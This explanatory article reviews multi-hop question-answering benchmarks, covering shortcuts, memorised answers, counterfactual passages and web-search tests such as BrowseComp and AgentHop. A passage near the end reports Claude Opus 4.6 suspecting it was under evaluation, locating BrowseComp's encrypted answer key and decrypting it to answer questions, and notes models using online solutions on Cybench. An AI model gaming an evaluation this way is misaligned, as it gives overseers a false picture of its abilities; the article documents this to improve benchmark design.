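A model that takes a shortcut may still be capable of the full reasoning, just as the students could presumably have followed both hops if they had needed to. But a high score doesn't show that a model can follow both hops, because models that can and models that can't will do equally well on the bonobo question. They will perform differently on a text about two animals.

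### Stronger distractors

Min and colleagues tested whether stronger distractors would remove the shortcuts that weak ones may create in HotpotQA. They replaced the original distractors with the paragraphs that their single-paragraph model ranked as most likely to contain the answer, and the model's score fell from 67.1 to 46.8 F1. Retraining it on distractors chosen the same way raised the score to 60.1. Choosing only paragraphs about the same type of thing, such as people, lowered the original model's score further, to 40.7, but retraining raised it to 58.4.

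Adding more distractors was not enough either. The single-paragraph model still scored 53.1 with 500 paragraphs from a Wikipedia search plus the two supporting ones. MuSiQue's combination of filtered questions and closely matched distractors worked better against such models.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying Multi-hop Question Answering through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training*, kept HotpotQA's distractors but removed the easy questions. This left 1,653 of the 7,405 development questions, all of which a single-paragraph model had scored zero on. When given pairs of paragraphs, that model scored 30.1 F1 on those questions. Their own model, trained not to be confident when evidence was missing, scored 44.6 using sentences it had selected as evidence. It also scored slightly higher than the single-paragraph model on the full set, 70.2 against 68.7, so discouraging shortcuts didn't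 lower its accuracy. But a single-paragraph model can fail a question for reasons other than needing two hops, such as a wrong official answer, so the smaller set isn't purely multi-hop.

### Repeating the tests on general models

All of these results come from models built between 2019 and 2021 and fine-tuned on the benchmarks. Prompted models haven't been fine-tuned on them, so they may not use the same shortcuts.

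Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, repeated three of the tests on general language models. The table compares their results for Llama-2-13B with the earlier ones:

| Test | Earlier fine-tuned models | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| AddDoc's fake paragraphs | Exact match fell from 42.3 to 26.7 | F1 rose from 50.3 to 51.7 |
| Correct answers with a failed sub-question | 38% to 49% | 21% |
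| Supporting facts never shown together | 54.4 of 71.9 F1 | 44.2 F1, against 68.7 on ordinary questions |

The fake paragraphs didn't lower the scores of two larger models either. Matching keywords evidently don't cause errors in general models as they did in the 2019 model. The sub-question result also improved, though Bhuiya and colleagues counted any answer with an F1 above 0.5 as correct, a more lenient rule than the one used for the older figures.

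The third test shows much less change. Llama-2-13B could still answer many questions with a supporting paragraph missing. Resistance to AddDoc therefore shows that a model avoids one shortcut, but it doesn't show that the model follows the intended steps. Bhuiya and colleagues found that these models were vulnerable to complete but false chains of facts, which are harder to reject than a paragraph with matching words.

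GPT-4 was not fully consistent either. Schnitzler and colleagues report that on 28.7% of their questions it answered the original two-hop version correctly but failed at least one of its sub-questions.

These models are now old too. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent ones with 967 four-hop questions that have a separate sub-question for each hop. When they reasoned in writing, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite correctly answered between 92% and 96% of the sub-questions for each of the first three hops, and about 80% for the last. Each sub-question came with the right answers to earlier hops.

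On Omanic questions where models got every sub-question right, they chose the correct option for the full question only about 60% of the time when answering directly. Writing out their reasoning added 22 points. These failures are the reverse of a shortcut, because the models could answer each step but did not combine the steps. However, Omanic supplies no passages, so it tests how models combine remembered facts more than how they read.

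In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took questions from the older benchmarks HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue that three models from 2026 had answered correctly, and removed marked evidence. Most of the answers stayed correct. Current models therefore still don't need all the marked evidence, either because other text in the context reveals the answer or because the models learned it in training.

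## Answers recalled from training rather than read

Yun and colleagues gave a language model MuSiQue's question "Who founded the company that distributed the film UHF?" without any text. It answered "Mike Medavoy", which is the reference answer. Although the question comes from a reading test, the model answered it from parametric knowledge, the facts that a model stores during training. The third premise in the argument from score to ability, that the facts a model needs come from the intended source, was therefore false in this case.

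### What the model may have remembered

The model could have arrived at Medavoy in several ways:

- It remembered the test question and its answer. MuSiQue's development questions are public, so they may have been in the training data.
- It remembered only the last fact. It may have associated Medavoy with founding a film company, and named him without working out who distributed *UHF*.
- It remembered both that Orion Pictures distributed *UHF* and that Medavoy founded Orion, and combined the two facts.

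The answer alone doesn't show which of these happened. Orion had five founders, and the model named Medavoy, the one in MuSiQue's answer key, which weakly suggests that it had memorized the question. But Medavoy may also be the founder whom other texts mention most often.

An answer recalled from training is not evidence of reading comprehension. If the model combined two remembered facts, it did multi-hop reasoning, but if it memorized the question, its answer is not evidence of reasoning either.

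*CofCA* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines contamination as a benchmark's test data appearing in a model's training data. Keeping the questions secret would prevent a model from memorizing them, but most multi-hop benchmarks take their passages from Wikipedia, which models usually train on.

Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, tested how well models that had trained on HotpotQA's articles could answer its questions with no text supplied. They continued training three small models on the articles, then fine-tuned them on HotpotQA's training questions. The models learned to write out the relevant articles from memory before answering. On separate questions from the easy subset, they got between 57% and 64% right. When the researchers put two articles into each training sequence instead of one, the models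 got between 64% and 72% right.

The models could answer questions correctly without remembering the articles accurately. The largest, Llama 3.1 8B, answered 64% of the questions correctly after training on one article at a time, but in 44% of the cases where it recalled the title of a relevant article, it got the content wrong.

### The compositionality gap

A model that can correctly answer who distributed *UHF* and who founded Orion may still fail when asked who founded the company that distributed *UHF*. Press and colleagues named this failure the compositionality gap in 2023. Researchers measure it as the share of multi-hop questions that a model gets wrong, counting only those for which it answers every single-hop question correctly.

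We can work out the gap for two older models from counts that Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, published for MQuAKE, a set of questions with up to four hops:

| Hops | GPT-J-6B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 298 of 531 (56%) | 420 of 1,029 (41%) |
| Three | 366 of 499 (73%) | 477 of 807 (59%) |
| Four | 178 of 220 (81%) | 397 of 672 (59%) |

Llama 3 8B therefore failed about two in five of the two-hop questions for which it knew both facts.

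The model may not have reached all its correct answers by following the steps. Liu and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which they could read each entity from the model's internal activations. On two-hop questions, they could usually read the bridge entity before the final answer, as expected if the model reasons step by step. On four-hop questions, they could read the final answer slightly earlier, on average, than the first bridge entity. The model may have formed a tentative answer before it had worked through the chain.

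Some questions let a model guess the answer from their subject. Suppose a model has to name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. It is meant to recall that Johansson was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the games that year. But Johansson is American, so a model can guess "United States" from her name alone. A fair test of whether models can reason without writing out the steps has to avoid questions whose subject suggests the answer.

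### Newer models without written reasoning

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, avoided most such associations by linking the facts through numbers. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon, but few texts are likely to mention the two together. Always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. The models had to answer at once, without a chain of thought:

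| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance.

Greenblatt boosted the scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 by adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, which gave the models more text to process but no more information. This raised Gemini's two-hop score from 46% to 60%, so the model apparently used the extra computation to find the answer.

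In a related experiment, Greenblatt asked for the sum of two remembered numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death. Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0% right and Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7%. When the models instead had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, they got 36.0% and 7.3%. Both models could recall facts and add them up, so the difficulty seems to lie in using a newly computed result to look up another fact.

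Gemini's scores could be wrong because users can't switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt began the model's reply for it and marked any answer that came with reasoning as wrong, but some hidden reasoning could have gone unreported. Models released since then probably do better on such questions, because *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study from OpenAI, links better text prediction to better reasoning without written steps.

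Most people now use models that can reason in writing, and doing so makes it easier for a model to combine facts. Once a model has written "Orion Pictures", it only has to answer a single-hop question about Orion. This makes the problem for reading benchmarks worse, because a model that combines remembered facts more reliably can answer more questions without the passages.

### Facts that training has already joined

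A model's ability to combine two facts seems to depend on what it saw in training. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested this with 100,000 invented people, each with a birthday, a birthplace, a friend, an enemy and other attributes. They trained small models from scratch on everyone's biography. For only one of two groups of people, the training text also included facts that joined two relations, such as the birthday of someone's friend. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about some people in that group and tested them on the rest.

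Without the joined facts, a model could answer 97% of single-hop questions but almost no two-hop questions. With the best mixture of joined facts, it answered 76% of two-hop questions about people in the exposed group who weren't in its fine-tuning data. Its accuracy for people in the other group stayed at about 1%, although it could recall most of the single facts about them. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the model had learned associations about particular people rather than a general method of combining facts.

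Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, based on a small model they trained on symbols. The model processes a question in a fixed series of layers. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge entity, and the upper layers then have to look up a fact about it. But when the model learned that fact in isolation, its lower layers did the lookup and its upper layers only passed on the result. The upper layers learned to do the lookup only if the training data also used the fact as the second hop of some other question.

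The model could combine facts it had only seen separately when Zhang and colleagues made its upper and lower halves share their weights and ran the text through twice. This result may not carry over to ordinary language models. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) designed a related model that answered questions that required combining facts this way almost perfectly when they trained it only on the answers. When they trained it to predict every word, as language models are trained, its accuracy rose and then declined.

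These models are all tiny by current standards, and Gemini 3 Pro's results show that large models can combine some facts that no text is likely to have connected. Many common facts, such as the atomic numbers of elements, may have appeared as second hops in the large models' training data. Plenty of texts also mention *UHF*, Orion and Medavoy together. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), which taught invented facts to existing models, including GPT-4o, fits this account. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

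Recall from training matters for HotpotQA because the benchmark by design pairs articles that link to each other. Facts from linked articles are the most likely to have already appeared together in other texts.

Small models can fail at multi-hop questions even when the prompt supplies the facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test with three sentences that give people's birth years, three that say who was born in the same year as whom, and a question about one birth year. Guessing among the three years scores 33.3%. The models tested had up to 8 billion parameters. Only the largest reached about 50%, and most of their advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. Larger models do far better. When Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables of all the facts it needed and repeated the tables and the question in the prompt, it answered two-hop and three-hop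 questions perfectly.

### Swapping a name in the passage

A model that correctly answers a question about a passage may still be drawing the answer from memory. Researchers can tell whether it used the passage by replacing it with a counterfactual context, a version rewritten with invented facts so that the correct answer differs from the one the model may have learned in training.

The simplest method is to swap one name in the passage. In one example, *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) replaces the Houston Astros in a passage about baseball's 2017 American League championship, so that the series "pit Hodgson against the Yankees". When asked who won the American League, a model still answered "the astros".

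That isn't a very fair test, although it looks like a clear case of ignoring the text. Hodgson sounds like a person, not a baseball team, and the quoted sentence doesn't say who won, so a careful reader could easily decide that the passage had a mistake.

How often models answer from memory also depends on their training, because a model can learn to rely on its passages if they are usually right. In the 2021 experiments, adding altered passages to the training data made answering from memory less common. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that models rarely gave the remembered answer if they used a search program that usually found the right passages.

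### CRiT-QA: replacing the whole chain

Swapping one name changes only one fact. *CRiT-QA* replaces every answer along a MuSiQue question's chain and keeps the question itself. A language model does the rewriting. For the *UHF* question, suppose it invents a company called Larkfield Films and a founder called Dora Venn:

1. **Extract the chain.** MuSiQue records the single-hop questions and their answers, which the language model turns into triples: (*UHF*, distributed by, Orion Pictures) and (Orion Pictures, founded by, Mike Medavoy).
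2. **Replace the answers.** The film and the relations stay the same, but the chain now runs from *UHF* to Larkfield Films to Dora Venn.
3. **Rewrite the paragraphs.** The supporting text now describes Larkfield as the distributor and Venn as its founder.
4. **Invent false chains.** There is one for each hop. The first leaves the true chain immediately, perhaps through a company that insured *UHF*. The second correctly reaches Larkfield but then goes to someone who sued it. Each false answer is the same type of thing as the true one.
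5. **Add the false chains to the context.** The language model writes a short paragraph for each false link.

A model now gets the question wrong if it recalls Medavoy or picks the first person it finds connected to Larkfield.

Yun and colleagues told the models to answer only from the text, and tested two of them with different parts of the context. These are the exact match scores:

| What the model receives | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-7B |
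|---|---|---|
| Original supporting paragraphs | 59.08 | 34.96 |
| Rewritten paragraphs | 50.86 | 24.77 |
| Rewritten paragraphs and false chains | 47.74 | 19.30 |
| No text | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The zeros confirm that neither model could produce the invented answers from memory, so every point in the two rows above them required some use of the text. When the paragraphs contained facts the models had never seen, Gemini kept 86% of its original score and Qwen kept 71%.

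The effect of the false chains is less certain. The table gives Gemini's score on the full test as 47.74, but the paper's main results give it as 44.27, with 44.89, 45.13 and 40.74 for two, three and four hops. No average of those three scores can be as high as 47.74, which supports the lower figure. If 44.27 is right, the false chains lower Gemini's score by 6.6 points, about twice the drop in the table. Qwen's score is 19.30 in both places.

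It is also hard to say how much of the eight-point fall from the original to the rewritten paragraphs is due to memory. Gemini may no longer have been able to rely on remembered facts, or those facts may have interfered with its reading. Counting how many of its wrong answers were the original answers, such as "Mike Medavoy", would help separate these explanations, but Yun and colleagues don't report this.

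The rewriting could also have introduced errors that lower scores. If the language model changed the distributor in one sentence and missed a later mention of Orion, the passage would contradict itself. Yun and colleagues didn't measure how well people do on the rewritten questions, which would have shown how many are still answerable. They do warn that machine-written paragraphs may have a recognizable style that gives models a shortcut, which would raise scores.

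All ten models in the study date from 2025 or earlier. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 40.25 and 30.02, so CRiT-QA still had plenty of room to distinguish between models of that generation.

### CofCA: new questions about rewritten passages

In *CofCA*, Wu and colleagues had a language model replace names and other key phrases in 300 Wikipedia passages, then had the text translated into Chinese and back to change its wording. A language model wrote a two-hop, a three-hop and a four-hop question for each passage, along with a sub-question for every hop. People checked the grammar, searched the web to make sure the facts were invented, and confirmed that the passages supported the answers.

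These checks make CofCA less vulnerable to rewriting errors than CRiT-QA, but CofCA's main comparison is weaker because its questions are new. GPT-4 scored 69.9 exact match on HotpotQA and 53.1 on CofCA's two-hop questions, and some of that difference may be because CofCA's questions are harder.

Wu and colleagues also rewrote 300 HotpotQA passages in stages, which gives a closer comparison:

| Passages | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
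|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.35 | 78.35 |
| Names and key phrases replaced | 65.62 | 71.55 |
| Also translated into Chinese and back | 63.49 | 68.18 |

The first step lowered each model's score by six or seven points, similar to Gemini's loss on CRiT-QA. The translation took off another two or three, even though it was supposed to change only the wording. Wu and colleagues think the familiar sentence structure had still been helping the models. Translation errors would also lower scores, so the last row is poor evidence about memory.

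CofCA's sub-questions also show that removing memorized answers doesn't fix the other problems with multi-hop tests. GPT-4 answered 44.3% of the two-hop questions correctly in this part of the study. For nearly a fifth of those correct answers, it got at least one sub-question wrong, so it may have taken a shortcut through the invented text. It also failed a quarter of the full questions for which it had answered both sub-questions correctly, so the compositionality gap appears in reading tests too.

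### When a model should doubt the text

Yun and colleagues argue that a model's use of stored knowledge undermines the validity of a reading test. That is true if the score is supposed to show that the model can find and combine facts in a text. But someone who asks a chatbot who founded Orion usually wants the correct answer. If the model finds a web page that wrongly names Dora Venn, the user is better off being told that the page is wrong.

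How a model should use a text depends on how the text relates to what the model learned in training. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (2025) distinguishes texts that reinforce this stored knowledge, add to it, contradict it or are unrelated to it. The texts in ordinary benchmarks mostly reinforce it, so a right answer could have come from the text or from training. A company's internal documents mostly add to it, and a useful model has to combine both sources.

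The difficult case is a text that contradicts what the model learned in training. A recent news article about a company's new director should override that knowledge, but a hoax should not. One of the main failures in the 2025 experiments, which included GPT-4o, was that models ignored the text and relied on stored facts. This is a fault when the user has asked the model to accept a premise for the sake of argument, but it could be good judgment when the premise is an error in a web page.

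CRiT-QA and CofCA avoid part of this dispute by telling models to use only the text. A model that answers "Mike Medavoy" anyway has failed to follow an instruction, even if the answer is true. The same failure could cause harm in work with documents. If a contract sets a notice period of 45 days, a lawyer who asks about that period needs the answer 45, even if nearly every similar contract sets 30.

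Because the instruction tells the model to trust the text, the test can't measure whether the model can judge when to trust it. Measuring that would require both reliable and unreliable passages, and scoring that rewards the model for telling them apart. A test of reading alone can avoid conflicts between the passage and what the model remembers by using only invented people and places, since the model has no stored facts about them to recall and no reason to doubt what it reads.

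## Newer tests with long documents and web search

CRiT-QA and CofCA change the facts in a passage but still give the model every passage it needs. People doing research seldom start with everything they need, and have to find a figure in a long report, notice a detail that matters, or search for a document that may not exist. HotpotQA's full-wiki setting required models to search Wikipedia, but only the opening paragraphs of its articles. Newer tests place the facts within stories or very long documents, or require the model to find them on the web.

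### Finding, reading and reasoning in one score

Suppose a question needs three documents, and a model has a 90% chance of finding each one and a 95% chance of reasoning over them correctly once it has all three. If these events are independent, its chance of answering correctly is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 69%.

The rates are invented, but they show how a modest weakness in finding documents can lower a score more than a weakness in reasoning. Perfect reasoning would raise the score only to 0.73, while finding each document 97% of the time would raise it to 0.87. Readers can't tell from the score alone which weakness a model has, because a model that found every document and reasoned correctly 69% of the time would get the same result.

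In practice, a model's failures are probably correlated. If the first document names the second, a model that misses the first will often miss the second too. Its failures then fall on fewer questions, so it finds all three documents more often than the multiplication suggests. The calculation also leaves out models that answer from memory.

### MuSR: clues in a story

Sprague, Ye and colleagues built MuSR in 2023 to test everyday knowledge and long chains of reasoning together. All the clues are in a story of roughly a thousand words, so the model doesn't have to search for anything. The 756 multiple-choice questions consist of 250 murder mysteries, 256 puzzles about where someone would look for an object, and 250 about assigning people to jobs.

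A program first sets the answer. In a mystery, the murderer has a means, a motive and an opportunity, and the other suspect lacks one of them. GPT-4 breaks each of these down into smaller facts, then writes a story that states some of them and leaves out the everyday premises that connect them. A story might mention that a suspect is a vet who carries sedatives and leave the reader to work out that she could have poisoned someone.

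People scored 94.1% on the mysteries, 95.0% on the object puzzles and 100% on the job assignments. GPT-4 scored 80.4%, 60.9% and 68.4% on the same tasks, where guessing would get about 50%, 25% and 33%. GPT-4's scores predate models trained to reason at length, so they are weak evidence of how current models would do. They also don't show whether its errors came from missing a clue, lacking a premise or losing track of the argument.

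### FRAMES: the same questions with and without articles

FRAMES, which Krishna and colleagues released in 2024, has 824 questions that each need between 2 and 15 Wikipedia articles. One question asks for the name of a future wife who has the same first name as the mother of the 15th first lady of the United States, and whose surname is the maiden name of the second assassinated US president's mother. The reader has to identify Harriet Lane and James Garfield, then combine the first name of Lane's mother, Jane, with the maiden name of Garfield's mother, Ballou.

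The researchers tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same questions under different conditions:

| What the model receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 40.8% |
| Four articles from one keyword search | 47.4% |
| Articles from several rounds of searching | about 66% |
| All the relevant articles | 72.9% |

The model could answer two fifths of the questions from memory, so its score with search doesn't measure searching alone. Giving it every relevant article raised its score by 32 points. It still missed the remaining 27% of the questions, which suggests problems with reading, reasoning or the reference answers.

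Recent models have largely overcome that last difficulty. Tao and colleagues gave three models from 2026 the source articles for 81 FRAMES questions, and the models scored between 97.5% and 98.8%. The 81 questions were a selected group and may be easier than the rest, but scores on FRAMES with the articles supplied are evidently close to the maximum.

### LongBench v2: long real documents

Bai, Tu and colleagues released LongBench v2 in 2024. It has 503 four-option questions about real material between 8,000 and 2 million words long, including reports, code repositories and records of long conversations. Educated contributors wrote the questions. The team sent back any question that three models all answered correctly or that an expert could answer within three minutes.

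Experts who had the documents and a search function scored 53.7% with a limit of 15 minutes per question, so their score doesn't show how well they would do if they had time to read the documents. The best model at the time, o1-preview, scored 57.7%.

Tao and colleagues tested 16 models from 2026 on 216 of the original questions. All of them beat the experts' score, but their scores fell within a narrow range, from 58.3% to 72.2%. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest at 72.2%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 70.4% and its successor, Gemini 3.6 Flash, at 68.1%. With 216 questions, the standard error of each score is about three points, so this order is weak evidence about which model reads better.

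Models still miss more than a quarter of the questions in LongBench v2, but their scores are close together. The same models differ far more on a version that Tao and colleagues rebuilt so that every piece of evidence is necessary. The questions that models miss in the original may be very hard, or some may have disputable answers, and the scores aren't enough to tell which.

### BrowseComp: hard to find, easy to check

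BrowseComp, which Wei, Sun and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025, has 1,266 questions and gives the model no documents. It tests agents, which are models that take actions such as searching and opening web pages, look at the results, and decide what to do next.

The writers started from a fact and worked backwards to a question. One published example asks for a paper from a particular conference series whose first author studied at Dartmouth and whose fourth author studied at the University of Pennsylvania. Anyone with a candidate paper can check it in a few minutes by looking up two people, but finding the paper may mean going through the author lists of thousands. The writers also confirmed that several models failed each question and that a few simple searches didn't turn up the answer.

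Other question writers, working without AI and allowed to give up after two hours, reached an answer to 29.2% of the questions they tried, and about 86% of those answers matched the reference answer. GPT-4o scored 0.6% without web access and 1.9% with it, so web access alone wasn't enough to do well. OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent trained for long searches, scored 51.5%.

By September 2026, the leading models had passed 90%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists these scores:

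| Model | BrowseComp |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4% |

The top three scores on BrowseComp are only 14 questions apart. How developers run a model can affect its score more than which model they use. Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% when several agents shared the work (R&D World, 2026). Top scores are thus close to the maximum, and a lead of a point or two among them means little unless the models were run the same way.

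A high score also doesn't prove that a model found the answer by searching. The questions have been public since 2025, and a model may recall a likely answer and use the web to confirm it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a newer test, raises this possibility in its subtitle, *Are Search Agents Searching, or Just Verifying What They Already Know?*

### BrowseComp-Plus: a fixed collection of documents

An agent's score on the live web depends on its search engine, what that engine returns that day, and which pages are still online. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) removed this variation by giving every agent the same 100,195 documents to search.

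BrowseComp came with answers but no supporting pages. To find them, the team gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked for pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages, marking the words that supported each clue, and looking for replacements where the evidence was insufficient. To add distractors, the team had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones and collected the pages that a Google search returned for them.

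BrowseComp-Plus keeps 830 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, with an average of 6.1 evidence documents each. Most of the others were dropped because o3 gave no usable evidence, a page wouldn't download, or the student annotators couldn't complete the evidence. The remaining questions are probably somewhat easier to research than the full set, since o3 or a student documented every clue.

The team ran each model with two search programs. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the query, while Qwen3-Embedding-8B uses a neural network to compare meanings. They also gave two of the models all the marked documents directly:

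| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Documents supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 83.3% |

Each row shows how one model's score changes with the search program. GPT-4.1's score more than doubled with the better program, although the documents were the same. In a test on the live web, someone could easily have attributed that gain to a better model.

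With the same search program, GPT-5 scored twice as high as GPT-4.1 and searched far more, about 22 times per question compared with 9. Qwen3-32B searched less than once per question on average, even though it was instructed to use the search tool. Finding documents therefore depends partly on the model, which has to choose the queries and decide when to stop.

The last column comes closest to measuring reading and reasoning. GPT-4.1 missed only 6.5% of the questions when it was given the documents, which annotators confirmed contained the information it needed. So nearly all its failures with search came from not getting the right text. GPT-4.1 beat Qwen3-32B by 25 points when both had to search with the better program, but by only 10 points when both were given the documents, and some of that 10-point gap came from documents that were too long for Qwen3-32B to process.

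Supplying the documents also makes the reading easier, because it removes the distractors. A model that can combine six relevant documents might still be misled when they are mixed with dozens of irrelevant ones, so some apparent search failures could be failures to recognize good evidence.

Chen and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1 sometimes failed because the search tool returned the right document but showed too little of it. The tool showed only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each result. When they let the model open whole documents, its score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

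### AgentHop: following citations between papers

*AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) measures how well an agent finds and combines evidence within a single run. The agent starts from one computer science paper and has to answer a question whose evidence is in one or two others. It can reach them directly from the first paper's references or through a paper in between. On average, each question has 311 papers within two citations of the starting paper.

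GPT-5.4 wrote the questions from 7,205 papers and the citations between them. Each question has four options. One wrong option comes from the starting paper, another from a nearby paper that doesn't hold the answer, and a third from GPT-5.4's general knowledge. The team removed 68 questions that a panel of three models could answer from the starting paper alone, and 434 for which the panel couldn't agree on the official answer even with the right papers. After further checks, including a review by seven people, 1,011 questions remained.

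An agent has seven tools, for tasks such as searching titles and abstracts, listing references and reading a section. It also has a budget of 30 points, and reading a section uses 5, so it can read at most six sections. A run that uses up its points, its 20 turns or its token allowance without submitting an answer counts as wrong.

The benchmark records whether the agent opened a section of every paper that holds the evidence. It then calculates the share of those cases in which the agent answered correctly. Here are five of the 19 models, with separate figures for questions that need one paper and two:

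| Model | Opened the needed papers (one / two) | Correct after opening them (one / two) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.8% / 75.2% | 95.7% / 97.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.3% / 77.7% | 87.1% / 85.5% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.8% / 60.0% | 93.6% / 89.1% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 62.1% / 52.1% | 78.8% / 86.1% | 64.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 76.4% / 56.9% | 61.3% / 50.4% | 44.1% |

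Opus and Sonnet scored within a point of each other overall, but Opus opened the right papers more often and Sonnet made better use of them. Kimi found more papers than Gemma but scored 20 points lower, so work on Kimi's searching would do little to improve it.

The second measure depends on more than reasoning, though. An agent that reads the right paper and then runs out of tokens counts as having failed to use it. Gemini 3 Flash hit the token limit on 27.7% of all questions, which must account for some of its low score of 54.7%. The models also opened the right papers on different questions, so a model that found only the easier papers could appear better at reasoning than it is.

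Answering from memory is a bigger problem. Without any tools or papers, the six commercial models scored between 49% and 73%, when guessing would get 25%. By our calculation from the published rates, Gemini 3 Pro also correctly answered about 106 of the 185 questions (57%) for which it had not opened all the needed papers. Some of these answers may have come from abstracts or from ruling out poor options, but many probably came from training. AgentHop's overall accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of research ability than its record of which papers a model opened.

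Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.1%, so newer models have little room to improve on overall accuracy. They have more room in finding papers, since even the best model opened both needed papers on only 78% of the two-paper questions.

### Answers on the open web

A model with web access can also find the test's questions and answers online. This differs from contamination in training data because the model can look up an answer during the test even if it has never seen the question before.

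The most elaborate known case involved BrowseComp, whose makers had encrypted the answers to keep them out of search results. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 came to suspect that its question was from a benchmark. It went through known benchmarks one by one and checked 122 GAIA questions before ruling that benchmark out. It then identified BrowseComp, found the decryption method and password in public code, and wrote a program to apply them. When its web tool couldn't process the encrypted file, it found another copy and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

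The model did this on two questions. Anthropic's checks flagged 11 unintended solutions in that run. Most of the contamination came from ordinary leaks in places such as papers and blog posts, according to pkm-wiki's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*, a summary of Anthropic's account.

The leaks had little effect on the score. Anthropic blocked them and reran the 11 questions, and the model still got 8 right, so its multi-agent score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also found three more cases in the best single-agent run and marked them wrong, which lowered that score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Leaks like these can't explain how models went from about 50% to 90%, unless the checks missed a great many more.

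Leaks are a bigger problem when a benchmark's questions are widely copied online. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied six medical tests and distinguished three kinds of leak: links to benchmark material, pages with the question's text or source, and pages with both the question and its answer. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the agent Tongyi Deep Research found pages with both the question and its answer in about a quarter of cases. Gemini Deep Research visited such pages for 60 of 100 questions from another exam-based test.

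Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%. That figure is uncertain because they compared questions with and without leaks and assumed the two groups were equally hard, which their own results give some reason to doubt. On MedMCQA, Tongyi was right 97.5% of the time when it had found the answer, but only 61.7% when it had found the question's text without the answer. Reading the question's source shouldn't make an agent worse, so Tongyi probably searched longest on the hardest questions.

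Other kinds of test have the same weakness. NIST, a US government agency, found that GPT-5 and o3 had solved some tasks in Cybench, a cybersecurity test, using solutions from the internet. Testing can also create new leaks. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents* describes how some commercial websites turn each search query into a permanent public page, so one agent's queries about a test question can appear in a later agent's search results.

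An agent that can search only a fixed collection of documents can't find the answer key during a test unless the key is in the collection. The model may still have learned some of the answers in training.

### Realism against diagnosis

The case for web tests is that they resemble the work people want done. A journalist checking a claim has to decide what to search for, reject misleading pages and keep going after several failures. A test that supplies ten paragraphs, two of which contain the answer, measures none of this. For someone choosing a research assistant, a complete system's score on the live web is more useful than a score for reading alone.

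Scores on live web tests are hard to interpret as measures of reading or multi-hop reasoning. A system might score poorly because it used a poor search engine, ran too few searches or stopped too early. A high score might reflect good reasoning, or enough agents and computing time to make up for weaker reasoning.

Two tests of research ability can also rank models differently. Among ten models with scores on both, the rank correlation between AgentHop and BrowseComp was only 0.38, where 1 would mean the same order. AgentHop's correlation with GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, was 0.73. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that AgentHop measures general reasoning with evidence. But models also score highly on AgentHop without documents, which suggests another explanation, that both AgentHop and GPQA reward scientific knowledge. Ten models are too few to determine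 which explanation is right.

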